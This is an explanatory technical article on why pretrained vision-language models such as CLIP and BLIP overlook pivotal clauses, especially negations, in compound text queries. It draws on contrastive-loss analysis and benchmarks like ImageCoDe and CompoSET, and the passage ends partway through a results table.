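# Why pretrained vision-language models miss pivotal clauses in compound text and retrieve the wrong image

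## How a model matches text to images, and what it means to miss a clause

Text-to-image retrieval is the task of finding the image in a collection that fits a written description. The description is the query and the images are the candidates. A model scores how well each candidate fits the query, sorts the candidates by score and returns the highest-scoring ones. Photo libraries and online shops use this kind of search.

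The scoring is done by vision-language models, which are neural networks that learn from images together with text. Most come pretrained. A developer has already trained them on a very large general collection, and others use them as they are or adjust them slightly. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP and its successors work well when a short phrase names the main object in a picture. They are much less reliable when the right picture depends on one clause of a longer description, and they often rank the images as if that clause were absent.

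### The dual encoder

CLIP is a dual encoder. One network turns the text into a vector (a list of numbers), and another turns the image into a vector of the same length. Neither network has access to the other's input.

On the text side, the software lower-cases the sentence and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152. It then adds a start marker and an end marker. Radford and colleagues give the maximum length as 76 tokens, while *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) gives 77 for CLIP and 64 for SigLIP, a later dual encoder from Google. Text beyond the maximum does not affect the result. The tokens then pass through a transformer, a network that updates each token's vector, layer by layer, with information from other tokens. In CLIP's text encoder, each token receives information only from the tokens before it, so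 only the end marker can receive information from the whole sentence. The model projects the end marker's vector into the space that text and images share and discards the other vectors. In the smaller CLIP models, the resulting text vector has 512 numbers, regardless of the sentence's length.

Preprocessing usually shrinks the image until its shorter side measures, say, 224 pixels, then keeps the central square. Many CLIP models then divide the square into patches and process them with a second transformer. An extra position, the class token, gathers information from the patches, and projecting its final vector gives the image vector.

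The score is the cosine of the angle between the text vector $\mathbf{t}$ and the image vector $\mathbf{v}$:

$$s = \frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

CLIP scales both vectors to length 1, so their cosine similarity is just their dot product. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors. A search engine can compute all its image vectors in advance, so a new query needs only one pass through the text encoder and a large number of fast multiplications. However, the text encoder has to produce a fixed summary of the sentence without any information about the candidate images, including which detail will distinguish them.

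### Models that process text and image together

A cross-encoder takes a text and an image as one joint input. Words and image regions exchange information inside the network, which outputs a probability that the two belong together. This is usually more accurate than a dual encoder, but the whole network must process every candidate again for each query. In *Retrieve Fast, Rerank Smart*, Geigle, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021) estimated that one query over a million images would take up to 36 minutes on a single graphics processor of the time. They reduced this to 94 milliseconds by having a dual encoder pick a short list and a cross-encoder reorder it.

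A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text and answers in text, can do the cross-encoder's job. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models built at Alibaba from the same language model. The reranker receives the query, one candidate and an instruction to judge whether the candidate meets the requirements. Its score comes from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. The embedding model produces one vector per input and compares vectors by cosine. It is therefore a dual encoder, since the term describes how the computation runs. Using a newer or larger network does not by itself remove the single-vector summary.

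### The contrastive loss

Developers usually train dual encoders with a contrastive loss. They take a batch of images with their captions and compute the cosine of every image with every caption. Training then raises the scores of the true pairs relative to the other pairings. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, write the loss out in both directions. In the direction from image to text, image number $i$ contributes

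$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{e^{s_{i1}/\tau}+e^{s_{i2}/\tau}+\dots+e^{s_{iB}/\tau}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of pairs in the batch and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$, so $s_{ii}$ is the score of a true pair. The denominator sums over all $B$ captions, so the fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption among them. As that probability approaches 1, its logarithm approaches 0, and so does the loss. The loss for this direction is the average of $\ell_i$ over all images in the batch.

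The second half of the loss holds caption $i$ fixed and sums over images, with the scores $s_{1i}$ to $s_{Bi}$ in the denominator. This is text-to-image retrieval with the batch as the collection. The complete loss is the average of the two halves.

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in cosine matters. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but kept it from falling below 0.01. At 0.07, a caption whose cosine is higher by 0.01 gets about 1.15 times the weight. At 0.01, it gets about 2.7 times the weight, so a difference in the second decimal place can clearly favor one caption. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, which gave more than a billion wrong pairings to score against. The formula compares whole captions with whole images and has no term for individual clauses.

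### How to count successes

The standard measure is Recall@K, the share of queries whose labelled match appears among the top K results. *HADA* (2023), a paper on combining retrieval models, describes it as the common metric for this task. In symbols,

$$\text{Recall@}K = \frac{\#\{q : r_q \le K\}}{N}$$

where $r_q$ is the place in the ranking at which the labelled match for query $q$ appears, the numerator counts the queries with a place of K or better, and $N$ is the total number of queries. On 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with human-written captions, CLIP has a Recall@1 of 37.8%, according to Stone, Soltau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*.

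That figure overstates the failures, because other images often fit the caption too. Stone and colleagues took 500 of their own model's supposed failures and showed each to three raters. By majority vote, 70.2% of the retrieved images were acceptable. Their model's Recall@1 was 56.3%, so if the sample is representative, its first result was acceptable for roughly 87% of captions. The problem is worse for negated descriptions, since a great many images fit a phrase like "no dog". *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes using a multimodal language model as a judge, which is asked separately whether the retrieved image fits the query in general and whether the negated object is present.

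Recall@K can also make a model look better than it is, because a few nouns are often enough to find the right image in an ordinary collection. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) found that models retrieved nearly as well when the words in the captions were scrambled.

The alternative is to measure accuracy over a fixed candidate set. Each query comes with its own small set of images, only one of which is right, and accuracy is the share of queries for which the right image scores highest. *Image Retrieval from Contextual Descriptions* (Krojer, Adlakha and colleagues, 2022) uses sets of ten near-identical images, so guessing scores 10%; people scored 90.8%. Because the wrong images are so similar to the right one, recognising the general scene does little to raise a model's score.

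### The van example

Take the query "A man in a red shirt stands beside a van, and there is no text on the van" and two candidate images. The target shows the man beside a plain white van. The distractor shows the same man in the same pose, but the van has a company name on its side.

| Clause | Plain van (target) | Lettered van (distractor) |
|---|---|---|
| The man wears a red shirt | true | true |
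| The man stands beside a van | true | true |
| There is no text on the van | true | false |

The query is a compound text, a description made of several clauses that must all be true of the right image. A clause is any part of the description that can be true or false of an image by itself. The pivotal clause is the one that separates the right image from the other candidates, here the clause about text. Which clause is pivotal depends on the candidates as much as on the query. If the image of the lettered van were replaced with one of a man in a blue shirt beside a plain van, the clause about the shirt would become pivotal.

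The example is invented, but *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. For a query such as "a car is present but no traffic light", it classes images with a car and no traffic light as correct, images with both as confusing, and images with no car as irrelevant. The top five images that SigLIP2, a successor to SigLIP, retrieved for this query were all confusing ones, with almost equal scores of about 0.15. This is a single query chosen as an illustration, but it shows the usual form of the error, in which the results are on topic but violate the pivotal clause.

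### Three faults with the same symptom

Suppose the lettered van comes out on top. A little algebra narrows down where things went wrong. Let $\mathbf{t}$ be the text vector, and let $\mathbf{v}_P$ and $\mathbf{v}_L$ be the image vectors of the plain and the lettered van. The plain van wins exactly when

$$\mathbf{t}\cdot(\mathbf{v}_P-\mathbf{v}_L) > 0$$

Kim and colleagues use the same kind of subtraction for pairs of images that differ only in the negated object. The pivotal clause can affect the ranking only by changing $\mathbf{t}$, and only the part of that change along the difference between the two image vectors matters. This can fail in three ways.

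**The text vector does not represent the clause.** In that case, the vector for the full sentence is nearly the same as the vector for "A man in a red shirt stands beside a van", and incidental differences between the photographs determine their ranking. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, tested for this kind of loss without images by training a language model to reconstruct captions from their text vectors. For captions like "a cat that is not yawning", it recovered the exact wording 6.8% of the time from a small CLIP model and 58.4% of the time from a CLIP variant whose text encoder had first learned from ordinary text, so the loss is not inevitable. However, exact wording is a strict criterion, and a failed reconstruction does not prove that the vector has lost every trace of the negation.

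**The clause is represented but does not affect the score.** The clause changes the text vector in a direction nearly perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}_P-\mathbf{v}_L$, so the cosine barely changes. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found this pattern for colours in scenes with two objects. They trained probes, small classifiers that test what a model's internal vectors encode, to name the colour of a given object. On synthetic scenes of simple shapes, the probes were right 100% of the time from text vectors and 96% from image vectors. Yet when CLIP had to choose by cosine between the true caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right only 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They did not test negation, so it remains open whether "no text" has the same fault. An encoder that leaves out the clause needs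 retraining, but if the clause is encoded and only fails to affect the score, a light adjustment to the vectors may be enough.

**The image encoder misses the detail.** The two image vectors then hardly differ in how they represent the lettering, so no text vector can use it to separate them. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models photographs of two objects and four possible answers about what was in the picture. A small CLIP model named both objects 62.9% of the time when the main object was near the centre, but 31.9% when it was to the side or underneath. In the versions with a class token, they traced the loss to the last step, where the class token concentrates on the middle of the picture while other positions still hold information about the object at the edge.

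Lettering may be one of the easier details for a model to capture. According to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), about half the images in LAION-2B, a popular training collection, contain visible text, and CLIP models respond very strongly to it. The image vector probably encodes a company name across the middle of the van. It may not encode a phone number by the rear bumper, which the central crop could remove.

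### Scoring the clause alone

To help tell these faults apart, we can score the pivotal clause alone, "There is no text on the van", against both images, then score the whole text against the same images and compare the two rankings.

If the clause alone ranks the plain van first but the whole text ranks the lettered van first, the image vectors do encode the lettering, and the text encoder can express the clause on its own. The failure occurs when the clause is combined with the others. Either the longer text's vector loses the clause, or it retains the clause but with too little effect on the score. A probe on that vector can help decide which.

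Failure on the clause alone is harder to interpret, because the weakness may be in either the text encoder or the image encoder. With a negated clause, it helps to score the affirmative version too, "There is text on the van". If that ranks the lettered van first, the image encoder has captured the lettering, and the likely problem is how the text encoder handles "no". This outcome should be common, because *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that the output of CLIP's text encoder often fails to reflect the difference a negation makes.

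If the affirmative version also fails, the problem is probably in the image vector, but this is not certain. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that CLIP's text encoder was poor at picking out parts of objects, while a language model connected to CLIP's image encoder could identify them. The lettering might likewise be present in the patch vectors and missing only from the single vector that retrieval uses. Scoring an enlarged crop of the van is an easy further check.

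A random guess ranks a pair of images correctly half the time, so the test needs many pairs. The text should also stay fixed while the images vary. Scores of different texts on one image are harder to compare, because adding words can shift the score whether or not the words are true. Kargi and colleagues met this problem when they added one plausible but false detail to a short correct description. CLIP gave the correct short text the higher score in only 34.0% of cases. To rule out length as the only cause, they also added a true detail to the short text and checked whether CLIP scored that version highest, the short text second and the version with the false detail lowest. CLIP did so in 18.9% of cases, where a random order would give about 17%.

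## Evidence from descriptions written to separate near-identical images

Measuring how often models miss a pivotal clause takes thousands of descriptions in which a small detail distinguishes the correct image from nearly identical ones. ImageCoDe, a collection of ten-image sets by Krojer and colleagues, provides these descriptions, and all the published case studies below come from it.

### How the collection came about

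ImageCoDe contains 21,202 descriptions and 94,020 images. About four fifths of the descriptions belong to sets of video frames and the rest to sets of static pictures.

For the video sets, Krojer and colleagues split videos of social events, cooking and other subjects into shots. From each shot, they kept a frame only if its CLIP vector was far enough from those of the frames already kept, stopping at ten. For the static sets, they took a photograph from Open Images, a large public collection, and added its nine nearest neighbours by CLIP vector. Because CLIP's image encoder places these static pictures close together, they are probably harder for CLIP than for a model with a different image encoder.

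Paid crowd workers wrote the descriptions. Each worker saw all ten images, with the target marked, and described the target so that someone else could pick it out. Workers were told to include only the differences needed to identify it and not to mention the other images. Other workers then used the description to try to find the target among the ten images. A training description stayed in the collection if one worker succeeded, while a validation or test description needed at least two successes out of three. This check removed 26.5% of the descriptions.

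The remaining descriptions contain many small details, such as a spoon that "is not moving any of the food" or fingers just barely visible above a tyre. They average 23.3 words, compared with 15.3 and 10.6 in two similar collections. Very few exceed the models' length limits, so truncation does not explain the errors.

Krojer and colleagues also labelled 200 validation descriptions for nine difficult features, and another 800 for four of the nine. Negation occurs in 17.9% of the descriptions. Occlusion, where something is hidden or partly outside the picture, occurs in 45.5%, and co-reference, where a word such as "she" refers back to something already mentioned, occurs in 41.5%. Negation and occlusion are more common in the video descriptions (20.7% and 54.5%) than in the static ones (6.1% and 8.6%), while co-reference is about equally common in both.

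Another label, "context", applies to 47.3% of the descriptions. It covers descriptions that are literally true of several candidates but clearly meant for one, and descriptions of objects that a person can identify only by looking at the other images. For example, "Both hands are on the piece of bread closest to the person" is also true of a frame that is not the target. Because every clause is true of that frame, an error on ImageCoDe does not always mean that the model missed a pivotal clause. Dual encoders are at a particular disadvantage on these descriptions because they score each image without reference to the others.

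### The scores of 2022

Krojer and colleagues tested CLIP zero-shot, meaning without any training on ImageCoDe, and after several kinds of fine-tuning on the collection.

| | All (%) | Video frames (%) | Static pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 22.4 | 15.6 | 47.8 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with unrelated wrong images | 24.3 | 17.1 | 51.3 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with wrong images from the same set | 28.4 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
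| The same, with a module that compares candidates and knows the frame order | 29.9 | 22.0 | 59.8 |
| People | 90.8 | | |

The human figure is somewhat inflated because the check removed from the test set any description that fewer than two workers in three could solve. But the gap of about 60 points is far too large for this to explain.

Fine-tuning with unrelated wrong images added only 1.9 points. Replacing these with near-identical images from the same set added another 4.1 points, which suggests that the choice of wrong images matters more than extra training. The module that lets the ten candidates influence each other's scores did not help CLIP by itself (27.7%). A small further gain came when the module also received the order of the video frames.

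Two cross-encoders of the time, UNITER and ViLBERT, scored 19.8% and 19.3% zero-shot, below CLIP. Processing words and image regions together was evidently not enough to do well on this task. However, both models were smaller than CLIP and were trained on less data, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better.

All these scores are old and come from CLIP and its contemporaries, so they are little evidence of how well today's best models perform. The best entry on the ImageCoDe leaderboard, hosted by the research group McGill NLP, is 34.1%, from December 2022. *Preserving Multi-Modal Capabilities of Pre-trained VLMs for Improving Vision-Linguistic Compositionality* (2024) reports scores between 22.8% and 26.5% for CLIP variants with extra training on sentence composition, against 21.7% for the plain model.

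### How much the pictures explain

The low scores may arise because the candidate images are too alike for the image encoder to tell apart, regardless of the text. CLIP's accuracy on video frames is about a third of its accuracy on static pictures, which seems to support this explanation. However, by CLIP's measure, the video frames are closer together than the static pictures by a factor of only 1.13.

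Descriptions of video frames mention body parts far more often than descriptions of static images do (72.1% against 30.2%), and colours much less often (33.6% against 61.4%). A comparison between the two therefore varies both the pictures and the language.

To look for more specific causes of error, Krojer and colleagues correlated accuracy with properties of each example. Accuracy was slightly lower for longer descriptions (a correlation of −0.11 with the number of tokens) and somewhat higher for sets with more varied images (a correlation of 0.22 with the average distance between the CLIP vectors in a set).

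Both numbers look tiny, partly because the outcome for a single description is simply success or failure. For such an outcome, a correlation $r$ translates into a difference between averages:

$$\bar{x}_{\text{solved}}-\bar{x}_{\text{failed}}=\frac{r\,\sigma}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Here $x$ is the property, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $p$ is the share of descriptions that the model solves. With $p$ between 22% and 30%, the images in solved sets differed from one another more than those in failed sets, by about half a standard deviation. The solved descriptions were shorter by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Visual similarity therefore has roughly twice the effect of length, but most of the variation has other causes.

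Neither measure tests its explanation well. The visual measure uses CLIP's own vectors, so it cannot detect a difference that CLIP's image encoder misses. It also averages over all pairs in the set, although one close distractor is enough to cause an error. The length measure is unreliable because people may write more when the images are hard to tell apart, which would make longer descriptions harder to match to the right image even if the extra clauses caused no errors.

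*A Neural Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Framework for Image Retrieval from Linguistically Complex Text* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives slightly more direct evidence because it reports results by number of clauses. It presents NDCR, a method that splits each description into clauses. Fine-tuned CLIP found the target image for 27 of the 61 single-clause descriptions, or 44%. The rate was 31% with two clauses, 24% with three and 33% with four, though only 126 descriptions had four. CLIP generally made more errors on descriptions with more clauses, but it also failed on more than half of the single-clause descriptions, which had no other clause to obscure the pivotal one.

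A better test of the visual explanation is to keep the pictures and the model fixed and change only the text. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) did this in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, using a small CLIP model and ImageCoDe's validation sets. With the human descriptions, CLIP found the target 22.3% of the time. When they replaced these with captions from ClipCap, a captioning model that works from CLIP's image features, accuracy rose to 26.8% or 28.7%, depending on ClipCap's training data. They then trained ClipCap further with a reward for captions that let CLIP find the right image among a hundred, and the new captions raised accuracy to 34.0% and 36.2%.

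For at least 14% of the targets, CLIP failed with the human description but could find the image from another text, using the same image vectors. This rules out the strongest version of the visual explanation, that CLIP cannot distinguish the candidates at all.

This improvement does not show that the image vectors contain the details that people wrote about. A text vector identical to the target's image vector would always rank the target first, because its cosine with the target would be 1 and its cosine with any image whose vector points elsewhere would be lower. A caption generated from CLIP's image features can come closer to that vector by mentioning whatever CLIP encodes, whether or not that includes the position of the spoon. Captions from BLIP, a vision-language model with its own image encoder, brought much less improvement, giving 24.0%, or 24.7% after the same kind of reward training.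 Dessì and colleagues did not check whether people could find the ImageCoDe targets from the machine captions. Both the text and the pictures contribute to the errors, but these experiments do not measure how much each contributes.

### Accuracy by phenomenon

If models handle certain kinds of clause badly, they should be less accurate on descriptions that contain them. *ContextBLIP* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy by kind of clause for CLIP, BLIP and the paper's own model, which adds a small trained component to BLIP. The table combines these results with the frequencies from Krojer and colleagues.

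| Feature of the description | Share of descriptions (%) | CLIP, zero-shot (%) | CLIP, fine-tuned (%) | BLIP, zero-shot (%) | ContextBLIP, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 17.9 | 11.7 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 25.2 |
| Occlusion | 45.5 | 14.1 | 18.6 | 16.7 | 23.7 |
| Tiny or inconspicuous details | 26.3 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 19.7 |
| Context needed | 47.3 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 15.4 | 25.1 |
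| Co-reference | 41.5 | 25.3 | 32.5 | 28.9 | 36.1 |
| Spatial relations | 70.5 | 20.6 | 30.5 | 27.7 | 31.9 |
| Quantities | 48.5 | 23.7 | 30.9 | 30.9 | 39.2 |
| Image properties, such as blur | 12.0 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

The subsets are small. Lin and colleagues describe the data as 200 annotated samples, of which about 36 would contain a negation. But no whole number out of 36 gives 11.7%, while 21 out of 179 does. The first four rows therefore probably use the larger set of 1,000 annotations, and the last four the set of 200. If so, the row for image properties covers only 24 descriptions, and BLIP's 12.5% represents three correct answers.

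Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on negated descriptions is barely above chance, and even with 179 descriptions it has a margin of error of about 5 points. Fine-tuned ContextBLIP, at 25.2%, is clearly better than zero-shot CLIP, but its lead over fine-tuned CLIP (17.3%) could be partly luck.

Negation also explains only part of the low score. According to the annotations, about 93% of the negated descriptions go with video frames, on which CLIP does badly anyway. Krojer and colleagues give CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the validation set as 14.9% for video frames, 51.6% for static pictures and 21.8% overall. With 93% video frames, we would expect an accuracy of about 17% even if negation made no difference. The high share of video frames therefore accounts for nearly half of the drop from 21.8% to 11.7%. The remaining 5 or 6 points are only just outside the margin of error.

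For occlusion, the same calculation gives an expected score of about 16%. CLIP scored 14.1%, so occlusion has no clear effect beyond the difficulty of video frames. For tiny details, the expected score is again about 16%, but CLIP scored only 9.9%. This is the clearest shortfall of the three and the one that most suggests a weakness in the image encoder. However, the categories overlap. For example, "You can't see any of his elbow" contains both a negation and an occlusion. The labels also record only whether a feature occurs somewhere in the description, not whether it is in the pivotal clause.

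### The "there is no text" case

Li and colleagues give an example similar to the van example, in which their software split a description into two clauses, one of which was "there is no text". They report that pretrained vision-language models easily ignore such pivotal information and make errors as a result. The part of NDCR that scores the clauses before any logical step had the same weakness.

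The claim that a pretrained model "ignores" the clause "there is no text" is an interpretation of its wrong choice of image. Testing it would require the model's scores for that clause alone and, ideally, for "there is text", but the discussion of the case includes neither. NDCR scores each clause, but only after mixing in information from the whole description, so these are not scores for the clause alone. We therefore cannot tell from this case whether the error came from processing the text or the image.

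The image encoder may cause some of these failures. When Krojer and colleagues assembled the video sets, they discarded frames in which text-recognition software found too much text, so that workers would not describe on-screen captions. Any text left in those sets is therefore probably small or sparse.

### Cases with scores for a phrase alone

For several descriptions, Lin and colleagues printed the scores of all ten candidates twice, once for the full query and once for what they call the key contextual cue. Each set of ten scores adds up to 1. They used BLIP as a cross-encoder, which combines the text with the image before producing a match score, so its errors cannot be blamed on compressing the text into a single vector.

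In one case, the query describes a person in white on the left who is "just about to serve the ball with one hand". The cue includes the serve but omits the clothing and position. The table shows this case and two others, and a fine-tuned BLIP chose the wrong image in all three.

| Cue | Candidates that fit the cue | Full query: target / BLIP's choice | Cue alone: target / BLIP's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
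| A person is about to serve | not stated | 0.122 / 0.161 | 0.171 / 0.182 |
| Two thumbs are on the egg | 2 | 0.104 / 0.134 | 0.196 / 0.242 |
| The man's face is very blurry | 4 | 0.193 / 0.262 | 0.141 / 0.390 |

In the tennis case, BLIP still scores the same wrong image above the target when the text contains only the cue about the serve. If the other clauses were the only problem, removing them should have put the target first. This suggests that BLIP fails to ground the cue, or connect its words with what is visible in the picture.

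Two details weaken this reading. The wrong image's lead shrinks from 0.039 to 0.011 without the other clauses, so those clauses widened the lead even if they did not cause the error. Also, "just about to" is a matter of degree in a series of video frames. Lin and colleagues mark BLIP's choice as wrong, but they do not say whether the player in that frame is also about to serve.

ContextBLIP gets the tennis case right, but its scores also show some dilution. The target scores 0.304 with the cue alone, about twice the runner-up's score, and 0.206 with the full query, about 1.6 times the runner-up's.

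In the egg case, by contrast, a cue that works reasonably well alone loses influence when other clauses join it. The full query asks for two thumbs on the egg, no blur, and a blue dial that something has just begun to cover. Two candidates match the thumb cue, and BLIP scores them highest when it receives that cue alone. BLIP can therefore evidently use the cue, though an image with the wrong number of thumbs scores close behind. With the full query, the score of another image with the wrong number of thumbs rises from 0.045 to 0.131 and overtakes the target's.

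But the cue about the thumbs cannot separate the target from BLIP's choice, because both images fit it. The pivotal clause must be the one about the blur or the dial, and Lin and colleagues scored neither alone. The blurry-face cue has the same problem, because four candidates fit it, including BLIP's choice. The pivotal clause there may be the one about the hidden elbow, which has no separate score. A cue that seems important to a reader is often not pivotal, and the clause-alone test only works with a clause that is false of the distractor.

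In another case, the query describes two girls, one covering her face with her hand. The cue, "Two girls in the frame", again fits several candidates. Zero-shot BLIP scores all ten images nearly the same with both texts (between 0.099 and 0.101 for the cue), so the comparison reveals very little.

Lin and colleagues also show two errors on single-clause queries. Each query already tests a clause on its own, so other clauses cannot have caused the error. For "Two men facing each other", zero-shot BLIP gives the target image 0.099, the lowest score in the set, although the highest is only 0.101. For "The man's right eye is 40% visible", it gives the target 0.100 and a wrong image 0.105. It is still unclear whether BLIP misread the words or missed the detail in the image.

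The remaining examples involve GPT-4V, a multimodal language model that OpenAI released in 2023. One query describes an image in which no hands are visible and a hanger on a silver ball points almost straight down. GPT-4V chose a wrong image and added that it did not show any hands. Another query describes a girl with her mouth wide open and no teeth visible, and GPT-4V again repeated the negated clause while choosing the wrong image. Since GPT-4V repeated the negated clauses, it probably registered them but failed to check them properly against the images. Alternatively, the images it chose may have satisfied the negation and violated another clause.

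### What chosen cases can show

A single case can prove that a kind of failure exists. It can also rule out an explanation for that one error if the clauses are also scored on their own. For instance, the tennis case is hard to explain by dilution alone. The egg case shows that dilution does occur.

The printed examples cannot show how common each kind of failure is, because Lin and colleagues chose them to illustrate the advantages of ContextBLIP. In each one, ContextBLIP is right and its competitor is wrong. Across the whole test set, fine-tuned ContextBLIP was wrong about 64% of the time.

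An error shown in a paper may not recur when the prompt is reworded. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4V on three of the descriptions, using 20 wordings of the prompt for each. It found the right image 20 times for one description, 19 times for another and only 9 times for the third, so a single attempt at the third could have illustrated either success or failure.

### Images that differ by one edit

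Two video frames also usually differ in many small ways at once, so a model can choose the right one for a reason unrelated to the pivotal clause. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) removed most of these side differences. They generated 80 realistic scenes and then edited one thing at a time, such as the colour of a tin, the number of objects or whether an object is present. This gave 1,776 pairs of images, which differ in 8% of their pixels on average, compared with 97% in the earlier benchmarks they examined. One author reviewed every pair by hand and discarded 22.4% of the attempted edits.

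The two captions in a pair also differ only in the edited phrase. In the text-to-image test, each caption must score higher with its own image than with the other one. Random guessing passes both comparisons 25% of the time. Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders, and all performed at or below chance on the benchmark.

Scores below chance may seem odd, but they are what a missed clause should produce. Let $\mathbf{t}_1$ and $\mathbf{t}_2$ be the vectors of the two captions, and let $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ be the first image vector minus the second. Write $\mathbf{m}$ for the average of the two text vectors and $\mathbf{d}$ for half their difference, so that $\mathbf{t}_1=\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{t}_2=\mathbf{m}-\mathbf{d}$. The model passes when $\mathbf{t}_1\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}>0$ and $\mathbf{t}_2\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}<0$, which is the same as

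$$\mathbf{d}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}>|\mathbf{m}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}|$$

The left side is the effect of the edited phrase on the ranking, and the right side is the effect of everything the two captions share. If the edited phrase has almost no effect, the model ranks the same image higher for both captions, so it fails the pair every time and does worse than random guessing.

This is much stronger evidence than a handful of chosen examples, and it applies to dual encoders in general, including recent ones. It does not show where the fault lies, because a weakness in the text vector, the image vectors or the comparison would make the left side small. Delisle and Perona acknowledge that their benchmark does not identify the mechanism inside the model.

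## Why contrastive training leaves single clauses unchecked

Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders that differ in size and training data, and none reliably used an edited phrase to pick the right image. A likely common cause is contrastive training, in which a text encoder that ignores a clause usually has the same loss as one that uses it.

### The missing twin

Suppose a training batch contains the plain van from the earlier example, with a caption that ends "and there is no text on the van". It also contains the lettered van, whose caption is identical except that it ends "and there is text on the van". We call the second caption the twin of the first.

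If the text encoder ignores that clause, both captions have the same vector. They then have the same cosine with the image of the plain van, so the denominator of that image's loss contains the numerator at least twice. The probability of the true caption cannot exceed one half, and

$$\ell_i \ge -\log\tfrac{1}{2} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

However good the image encoder is, the loss can fall below this value only if the two captions have different vectors. In the text-to-image half of the loss, each image has the same probability under both captions because they share a vector. The probabilities of the two van images add up to at most 1, so the losses of the two captions also average at least ln 2.

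Without the lettered van and its caption, the batch would not favour a text encoder that distinguishes that caption from its twin, which remains in the batch. A second encoder could give the missing caption the same vector as its twin and otherwise agree with the first. Every caption in the batch would then have the same vector under both encoders, so the scores and the loss would be the same. The missing caption may appear in another batch, where the shared vector would match the lettered van slightly less well. But this would hardly affect the loss if the other captions there describe cats and birthday cakes.

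If exactly one other caption among CLIP's 400 million training pairs differs from a given caption by a single clause, and batches of 32,768 form at random, the two captions land in the same batch about once in 12,000 passes through the data.

Without a twin caption that differs only in one clause, the model can also reduce its loss very little once it has matched the main nouns. Suppose the true caption's cosine similarity to the image is 0.2 higher than that of every other caption in the batch. At a temperature of 0.01, each wrong caption has only $e^{-20}$ times the weight of the true one, and the loss for the image is about 0.00007. A twin that the model couldn't distinguish from the true caption would raise the loss to 0.69, roughly ten thousand times as much.

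The argument applies to some clauses more than others. A colour word helps to separate a caption from many others in the batch, so training rewards encoding it. Encoding which object has which colour helps only if the batch contains a caption with the same words arranged differently. Delisle and Perona found a gap of this kind when they tested 22 encoders. They counted a pair as passed only if each caption scored higher with its own image and each image scored higher with its own caption, which guessing achieves 16.7% of the time. The encoders passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the pairs when the edit changed one object's colour, but 21 of the 22 passed 5.8% or fewer when it exchanged the colours of two objects.

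Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) generalize the argument in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*. They prove that an ideal text encoder has "pseudo-optimal" counterparts, which reach the same minimum training loss but give some captions the same vector as versions with words swapped, replaced or added. One of their examples replaces "flowers" with "no flowers". The proof assumes unlimited training pairs and a smooth, invertible process that generates both texts and images. It shows that such encoders exist, but not whether training finds them.

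Chen and colleagues looked for signs of a pseudo-optimal encoder in practice by measuring how much CLIP's vectors for correct captions differ, as a group, from its vectors for altered ones. On the usual version of their scale, 0 means that a classifier cannot tell the groups apart and 2 means that it always can. The values were close to 1 without hard-negative training and between 1.84 and 1.91 with it. Chen and colleagues take the lower values as a sign of such an encoder, but those values are still well above 0, so the vectors retain some trace of the alterations even without hard-negative training.

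The fault lies in the combination of loss and data, because the same loss would reward attention to a clause if the training data often included examples that differed only in that clause. In *CLIP Won’t Learn Object-Attribute Binding from Natural Data and Here is Why*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) look to the data to explain why CLIP confuses "a yellow submarine and a blue bus" with "a blue submarine and a yellow bus". *How can embedding models bind concepts?* reports that small-scale models trained from scratch learned to match attributes to objects, even in new combinations, once their training data covered enough combinations, so encoding each input as a single vector evidently does not make such matching impossible.

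### Retrieval with scrambled captions

If a model rarely needs a caption's structure to match it to an image, destroying that structure should do only limited damage to retrieval. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on the 5,000 COCO test photographs by shuffling the words of every caption. In a separate test, they kept the captions intact but cut every image into nine pieces and shuffled the pieces. The table shows Recall@1 for text-to-image retrieval. X-VLM and FLAVA are two other vision-language models of the time.

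| | Intact (%) | Nouns and adjectives shuffled (%) | All words shuffled (%) | Image pieces shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (small) | 30.1 | 24.4 | 20.5 | 20.9 |
| FLAVA | 38.8 | 28.7 | 26.0 | 24.3 |
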